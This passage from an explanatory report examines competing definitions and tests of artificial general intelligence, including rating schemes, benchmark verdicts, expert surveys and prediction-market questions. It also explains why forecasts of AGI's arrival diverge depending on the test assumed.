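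The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. A claim that a particular model is an AGI has to rest on what that model can do. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from an unreleased model, so it is not evidence that Astra can make such discoveries. Nilsson's test would count the achievements of both systems, because it measures what machines can do together.

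### Scoring the definitions

J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration in Mexico, approached the problem from the other side and assessed the definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint from June 2026, sorts them into five families according to what they count as an achievement. It rates one example from each family as low, partial or high on five criteria:

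- whether competent people applying the definition would agree on the result;
- whether it requires breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing how a system performs;
- whether it says if the system must set its own goals;
- whether it specifies who or what the system has to match;
- whether the rule stays the same over time, so that old results remain comparable with new ones.

Aguilera Briones then applied each family to the sample claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is modeled on a common argument and isn't a quotation.

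| Family | Agreed result | Breadth | Goals | Comparator | Stability | Is the sample claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic substitution, as in OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
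| Human mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

Only the performance family supports the claim that AGI has already arrived, and it also has the lowest ratings. The claim and *A Definition of AGI* both compare systems with a "well-educated adult". The claim requires a system to beat such a person at many tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* requires it to match them across all ten abilities, which the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested did not do. People who accept the claim may therefore think a system has met the paper's standard when it has met only the claim's.

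Separately from the ratings, an audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. A vested interest does not make a definition wrong. For Huang's claim in the spring, Fridman supplied the criterion, Huang decided that AI had met it, Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, and no procedure existed for checking the claim. Aguilera Briones also worries about governments that write a foreign company's definition into their own rules, and argues that they must be able to contest and revise it. Handing the definition to a domestic ministry or a favoured national company would not solve the problem, because either could have its own interests.

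Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, grouped them, wrote the sample claim and assigned all the ratings. Nobody else has rated the definitions independently, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges, so a second person might give different ratings. At least two ratings look too generous. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues is rated "high" for agreed results, but it lets each examiner choose the questions, so competent examiners can reach different totals. Chollet's is also rated "high", although people who accept Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score still disagree about whether it amounts to AGI. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. The "no" for learning efficiency rested on a contest winner's 24% on ARC-AGI-2 and would be much harder to defend now.

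### Verdicts so far

The table gives the newest result for each of the main tests. "Never run" means nobody appears to have published a full attempt, and "no pass mark" means the designers set no score that would count as AGI. For the ten tasks in the Marcus-Brundage bet, the latest report comes from Marcus, who has a stake in the answer because he bet against AI. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread, quotes him as saying after Astra's announcement that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks.

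| Test | What it counts | Newest result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Share of human jobs that machines can do | Benchmarks cover parts of some desk jobs | Never run |
| GDPval | Pieces of office work as good as a professional's | 83.0% for GPT-5.4 | No pass mark |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects that a client would accept | 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 | No pass mark |
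| Turing test, up to 15 minutes | Judges who mistake the machine for the person | GPT-5 won 59% of its 15-minute games | Passed |
| Turing test, Kurzweil-Kapor rules | The same, over 24 hours of interviews | None | Never run |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Several days of unfamiliar work on a computer | None | Never run |
| Coffee test | Coffee made in a stranger's home | Robots have made coffee in easier conditions | Never run |
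| Robot college student | A university degree | ChatGPT earned a B in one course | Never run |
| Marcus-Brundage bet | Eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | No successes that Marcus knew of | Not passed |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten mental abilities of a well-educated adult | 57% for GPT-5 | Not passed |
| DeepMind's levels, "Competent" | Most cognitive tasks, at the median of skilled adults | The chatbots of 2023 were "Emerging" | Not passed |
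| DeepMind's ten faculties | Rank among ordinary adults on each faculty | Most of the tests don't exist yet | Never run |
| Anytime intelligence test | Reward earned in many simple environments | People and a basic algorithm scored about the same | No pass mark |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Actions needed to learn new games | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra | No pass mark |
| Suleyman's Modern Turing Test | Turning $100,000 into $1 million | An AI-run shop with the same budget is losing money | Never run |
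| OpenAI and Microsoft's reported threshold | Ability to earn about $100 billion | The companies dropped the AGI clause in 2026 | Never run |

Of the sixteen verdicts, one is a pass and three are failures. For the other twelve, either nobody has run the test or the test has no passing score. People who say that AGI has arrived and people who deny it both go well beyond what the tests have shown.

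### Why the verdicts differ

The newest results also come from different models, so the table can exaggerate how much the tests disagree. Astra, for example, has no published score on *A Definition of AGI* and might do much better than GPT-5's 57%. More testing would resolve some of the disagreement but not all of it, because the tests measure different things. GPT-5 passed the 15-minute Turing test, failed *A Definition of AGI* with a zero for storing memories, and produced work as good as a professional's in 38.8% of the GDPval comparisons, though it wasn't always run with the same settings.

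The tests would rarely disagree about a person, because someone who can do a paralegal's job can almost always hold a conversation, make coffee in a friend's kitchen and remember what the boss said yesterday. Since these abilities usually come together in people, nobody had to decide which of them "general intelligence" referred to. A machine with uneven abilities has some of them without the others, so whether it counts as AGI depends on which ability is tested.

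The result depends nearly as much on whom the machine is compared with. Chen and his colleagues compare a model with one person, who is ignorant of most subjects, while Nilsson's full list of jobs compares machines with everybody. Current models know more than any individual but still can't do most of what people collectively do for pay, so they can look superhuman by the first comparison and inadequate by the second.

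Some people think critics change the test whenever a machine is about to pass it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* traces this complaint to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, among others, and notes that chess stopped being a proxy for thinking after Deep Blue won. Forrester accuses Marcus of changing the test because he helped write *A Definition of AGI* but then judged Astra by the ten tasks in his bet.

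Dropping a test can be reasonable, since a narrow machine's success may show that the test never measured general intelligence. One way to tell a good reason from an excuse is to check whether the critic raised the objection before a machine passed. Block published his objection to the Turing test in 1981, more than forty years before language models passed it. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus made his bet in December 2024, before he signed the definition and well before Astra, so he did not invent the ten tasks to exclude Astra. But Forrester is right that several of them demand more than most definitions of AGI do.

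### Does AGI need an agreed test?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that people will never stop disagreeing about certain concepts, such as art and democracy, however much evidence they share. People who call something a democracy are praising it as well as describing it, so those with different values apply the word differently. Aguilera Briones suggests that "intelligence" is at least partly like this, without claiming that it meets all of Gallie's conditions. If so, better models and more benchmarks won't end the argument about AGI. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, doubts there will ever be a single test, since he thinks the "general" in the name probably rules one out.

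*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that measuring a concept like AGI badly is worse than not measuring it at all. For example, someone who defined happiness as the number of times a person smiles in a day would understand happiness less well than before. A bad AGI test can also do harm because companies may train their models to raise a published score.

This is a good argument against treating any one score as the meaning of AGI, but not against agreeing on a test for a particular purpose. The World Bank, for example, counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day. Researchers still argue about what poverty is, and nobody thinks someone living on $3.10 a day has escaped it, but the count shows whether extreme poverty is rising or falling. When the Bank raised the line from $2.15 in 2025, it recalculated earlier figures to keep them comparable with new ones.

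In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng wants something similar for AGI because he fears that hype about it could inflate an investment bubble. He recalls that inflated expectations led to the "AI winters" of earlier decades, when disappointed funders withdrew. If investors had agreed on a test beforehand, they could have asked Huang in September which score he meant.

A single convention for deciding when AGI has arrived probably wouldn't suit everyone. A regulator who wants safety measures in place before a dangerous system appears should prefer a test that systems pass too early to one they pass too late. A judge deciding whether a company has lost its contractual rights has no reason to prefer either mistake. The regulator and the judge could agree on every fact about Astra and still be right to use different pass marks.

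## How does the lack of an agreed test affect forecasts of AGI?

Anyone who gives a date for AGI has at least a vague test in mind, and changing the test can move the date by decades. The clearest evidence comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly asked AI researchers what machines will be able to do and when.

### Every task or every job

In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

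The forecasts put full automation 69 years after HLMI, though the two milestones sound almost identical. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because respondents forecasting full automation were told to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. They were also told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

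The order of the questions may partly explain why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI. The 774 people who gave a date for full automation first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". For the HLMI question, respondents also had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt scientific work, which removes one reason for a late date. Some researchers may also think that a job involves more than its tasks, such as deciding which task to do next. AI Impacts could check whether the order matters by leaving out the preliminary questions for half of the respondents.

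The gap appears in every survey in the table. The 2016 survey's date for full automation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away. The HLMI dates and the newest results come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
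| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The researchers who ran the latest survey still don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and questions may contribute. Even in that survey, changing the wording moves the forecast date by 56 years, while eight years of progress in AI, including the arrival of ChatGPT, moved the HLMI date by only 19 years.

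AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, but the answers were more than 18 months old by then. About 10% of the people it invited replied, and it analyzed 1,580 replies. The sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal that AI Impacts drew on.

Even the label "HLMI" doesn't always mean the same thing. In a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the main definition required machines to be collectively better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is easier than beating human workers at every task, and it doesn't require the machines to be cheaper. Plotting the 2019 result on the same chart as other surveys' results would therefore mix two milestones.

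### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling it. Two of its questions about AGI have more than 1,800 forecasters each, and both require a single system to meet four conditions.

The conditions for "weakly general AI" come from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the question. The conditions for the "first general AI system" also appear in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The table gives Metaculus' medians from late October 2026.

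| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject |
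| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer each |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions |
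| Who could do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Median date | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Both questions require a "unified" system, which could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a collection of narrow programs, which could pass Nilsson's test. A developer can settle either question by demonstrating the system or by making a confident and credible statement that it meets the conditions. In a dispute over weakly general AI, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. For the first general AI system, such a committee can settle the question even without a demonstration.

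The lower quartile of the forecast for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, which was already a month in the past. Forecasters collectively gave about a one in four chance that a system announced by then would turn out to qualify. A past date is possible because the official date is the day somebody first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges recognise it later. The forecasters were therefore uncertain about what existing systems could do as well as about future ones.

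On a third question, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI to follow weakly general AI by a median of 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because the forecasts come from different groups of people and medians don't add up exactly. But it makes sense for superintelligence to arrive before general AI only if the conditions for general AI include something unusually slow to achieve, such as building the model car.

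### How one missing item can hold a question open

On Metaculus, a system must meet all four conditions to count, so the date depends on whichever condition is met last. Forecasters disagree about which one that will be. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that for weakly general AI it is the Turing test, because that is the only condition in which someone is trying to make the machine fail. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader bet against weak AGI by that date because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

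The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, without ever awarding its silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the prize, and Metaculus resolved it a month after it opened, more than three years before the planned closing date. The question about weakly general AI could stay open because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but someone must decide which tests qualify. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the phrase to mean a test with reasonably well-informed judges who try to unmask the machine. On that reading, GPT-4.5's success against students and online workers, who mostly made small talk, probably doesn't count. A more lenient reading might have counted this condition as met in 2025.

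*Montezuma's Revenge* is still available, but AI companies have moved on to other games. A model that can learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 without instructions might well be able to learn this one too, but somebody would have to run the test and publish the result. Companies have little to gain from doing so because the game dates from 1984.

The mathematics condition could now disqualify nearly every system able to pass the exam. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 75th percentile. However, the condition also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. This was a sensible precaution against contamination in 2020, but training data drawn from much of the public internet probably includes far more, and outsiders usually can't check.

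A benchmark with faulty questions can also cause the first general AI system to fail. In 2024, researchers led by Aryo Gema at the University of Edinburgh found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked, including some with the wrong answer marked as correct. A system that knew virology perfectly could therefore score below 75% on it and fail the whole condition, while a system that had memorised the faulty answers could pass.

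Saturation also changes what the date means, because once systems can meet the easy conditions, a forecast for all four becomes a forecast for the hardest one left. In the question about the first general AI system, that is probably assembling the model car, so the 2030 date may depend more on robots' dexterity than on reasoning. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't assemble the car would leave the question open, unless the committee decided otherwise.

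These problems make changes in the median hard to interpret. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2027. By June 2026 the median had moved to June 2028, although AI systems had improved quickly in the meantime, and by late October it was September 2027. The median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved even more, from April 2030 in February 2025 to February 2033 by June 2026, and then to November 2030. Forecasters may have changed their minds about the technology or about whether anyone would run the tests, or different people may have been forecasting, and we can't tell which from the median alone.

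Giving a committee discretion solves some of this. Its members could ignore the faulty virology questions or accept a different game. But forecasters then have to predict how three people will vote as well as what machines will be able to do.

A system could also meet all four conditions without being an AGI, since none of them requires it to learn a new job. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets people bet on whether the market's creator will be comfortable calling the system that meets the conditions AGI. The market's estimate was a 76% chance that the conditions would prove too weak, but it had only seven traders, so the figure reflects little more than a few people's opinions.

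### A stricter Turing test

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, wrote a Metaculus question that depends on a single, much more demanding test. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) requires at least two hours of conversation. The judges and the human participants must all be experts on current AI and how it fails. The judges must do their best to expose the machine, and the human participants to show that they are human.

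The pass mark is low enough that a machine could seem noticeably less human than most of the people and still pass. At least half of the judges have to rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans, this means half the judges have to rank it above at least one person. If the judges couldn't tell the players apart, the machine would come last in only one ranking out of six, so about 83% of judges would rank it above at least one person, well over the half required.

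In October 2025, the median date 175 forecasters gave for AI passing one version of the Turing test was 10 May 2029. Barnett (2020) had asked about a different version in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, using the rules of the Kurzweil-Kapor bet, which include 24 hours of interviews. Forecasters gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass under those rules before 2030. By then, Jones and Bergen had already reported a pass in five-minute games. The question of when AI will pass the Turing test therefore had at least three reasonable answers at once, including that it already had.

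### A panel's verdict and an automated coder

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks when most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, so its forecasts don't depend on an exam or contest that might be abandoned before then. But the panelists are partly forecasting their own future opinions, and they could still disagree about whether a particular system meets the definition.

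That definition requires an AGI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It resembles Nilsson's employment test, but leaves out manual jobs and sets a much higher standard than doing the work "acceptably". In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported a median forecast of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

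The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave only an 80% chance. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The chance would reach 50% some years later, when the probability conditional on arrival before 2100 reached 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Reporting that experts give even odds of AGI by 2050 leaves out this assumption and makes the forecast sound earlier than it is.

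The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a much narrower milestone, an "automated coder", which is an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. It wouldn't need to know any law or be able to assemble a model car. The group cares about this milestone because such an AI could speed up AI research, and many of the effects people fear or hope for from AGI might then follow quickly.

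A forecaster could consistently expect an automated coder in 2029 and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI in 2050 if they thought other professions were much harder to automate than programming. Others think an automated coder would soon help automate everything else, so they expect the two dates to be close together. This disagreement is about how AI will develop, and readers can see it only when forecasters name both milestones.

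### What a pooled median hides

Suppose someone asks 100 forecasters what year AGI will arrive, without defining AGI. Half of them have in mind a test that a machine will probably pass in about 2028, and their answers are spread evenly from 2026 to 2030. The other half have in mind a harder test that a machine will probably pass in about 2045, and their answers are spread evenly from 2040 to 2050. The median answer is 2035, halfway between the latest answer in the first group and the earliest in the second, even though no forecaster in either group expects AGI to arrive that year.

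Now suppose that some forecasters start using the word differently, while everyone's expectations for both tests stay the same.

| Share who mean the easier test | Pooled median |
|---|---|
| 40% | About 2042 |
| 50% | 2035 |
| 60% | About 2029 |

If the share rises from 40% to 60%, the median drops by more than 12 years. A newspaper could then report that experts had drastically shortened their forecasts, although none had changed their mind about what machines would be able to do. The same thing happens if the forecasters keep their definitions but different people answer the next survey.

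Averaging probabilities instead of dates is also misleading. In the evenly split group, half the forecasters consider AGI by 2035 practically certain and the other half consider it practically impossible, so the average probability is about 50%, which doesn't describe anybody's view. Surveys can avoid this by describing both tests and asking every forecaster for a separate date for each.

The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the results. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, but more respondents said AGI already existed than chose that range.

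Cybernews provided a definition of AGI, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. But the definition doesn't specify the tasks, the pass mark or who judges, so researchers who accept it can still disagree about whether current systems qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the main ways of measuring AGI as different quantities rather than different estimates of one quantity. An average of forecasts that use different measures therefore has no clear meaning.

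### Four sources of disagreement

Two people who give different dates for AGI may disagree about the definition, the pace of progress, how reliable the system has to be, or how long a capability takes to come into general use. One can often separate these by changing one and holding the others fixed.

Suppose both people agree to define the goal as an AI with a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, meaning that it completes tasks of that length, roughly a working year, half the time. The longest time horizon METR had measured by May 2026 was at least 16 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes about seven doublings. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, April 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At four months per doubling, AI would reach the goal in about September 2028. At seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, it would get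 there in about June 2030. The 21-month difference comes entirely from the assumed doubling time.

The forecast date also depends on how reliably the model must succeed. In the simplified version of METR's curve, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, then compared with requiring 50% success on the year-long task, requiring 80% takes two more doublings, or eight months, and requiring 99% takes between six and seven more, or over two years. Two people who agree on the definition and read the same chart can therefore give dates years apart if one is forecasting a prototype and the other a dependable employee. All these dates assume that the trend continues far beyond the tasks METR has measured and applies to work other than software.

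The lag between AI's capability and its use matters most for forecasts about the economy. AI Impacts excludes this lag by asking what is feasible, as Nilsson did when he amended his test. People who expect AGI to be obvious from unemployment figures are including the lag in their forecasts, perhaps without noticing.

One study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities separates forecasts of AI's abilities from forecasts of its effect on jobs. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI can do years of research in days and act with as much independence as a chief executive. They estimated that 59.3% of American adults would be working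 or looking for work in that scenario, compared with about 61.9% now. Many people would call the AI in that scenario AGI or something beyond it, yet the economists expected it to lower that share by less than three percentage points in the short run. Forecasters who disagree about jobs in 2030 may therefore still agree about the technology.

Anthropic's survey of its own staff and the American public suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the staff thought AI would be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff know more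 than most people about unreleased models, but they also do work that AI is good at and have an interest in the company's success.

In the same survey, 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of workers expected it to be able to do most of their own job. The share of Americans who expect AGI soon therefore depends heavily on whether AGI means a machine that can make great discoveries or one that could take over their work.

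### Would it be better to forecast specific capabilities?

One response is to forecast particular capabilities instead of AGI. Forecasters can then find out within a few years whether they were right, and learn from their mistakes. The 2016 survey asked about 32 such milestones as well as HLMI. Respondents' median date for AI that could write a good high-school essay was 2026, and language models could do it about three years earlier. They expected AI to be able to drive a truck better than a person by 2027, which people will soon be able to check. It is too early to judge their forecast of 2061 for HLMI.

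Forecasters can agree much more closely when the question is specific. On Metaculus, 755 forecasters predicted the highest score on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran only from 94.4 to 98.3. The range was narrow partly because the benchmark was nearly saturated and the year was nearly over, but everyone was at least forecasting the same quantity.

Forecasting specific milestones works poorly for the distant future. Any benchmark that forecasters could name now will probably be saturated or abandoned by 2045, as has already happened to the Loebner contest and *Montezuma's Revenge* over shorter periods. A list of milestones can also include only abilities that somebody thought of in advance. A government deciding whether to redesign its pension system wants to know if machines will be able to do most paid work, including jobs that don't exist yet, and a predicted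 score on a puzzle benchmark is of little help with that.

Forecasts for separate capabilities can't be combined into a date for one system that has them all. Suppose forecasters give each of five capabilities a 50% chance by 2030. If progress on one usually brings progress on the rest, the chance that a single system will have all five by then could be close to 50%. If the five are independent, it is about 3% (0.5⁵), and it could be even lower if developers tend to give up one ability to improve another. Someone would have to ask forecasters about all five in one system, with a pass mark for each and a way to judge the result, and that would be another test of AGI even if the question didn't use the term.
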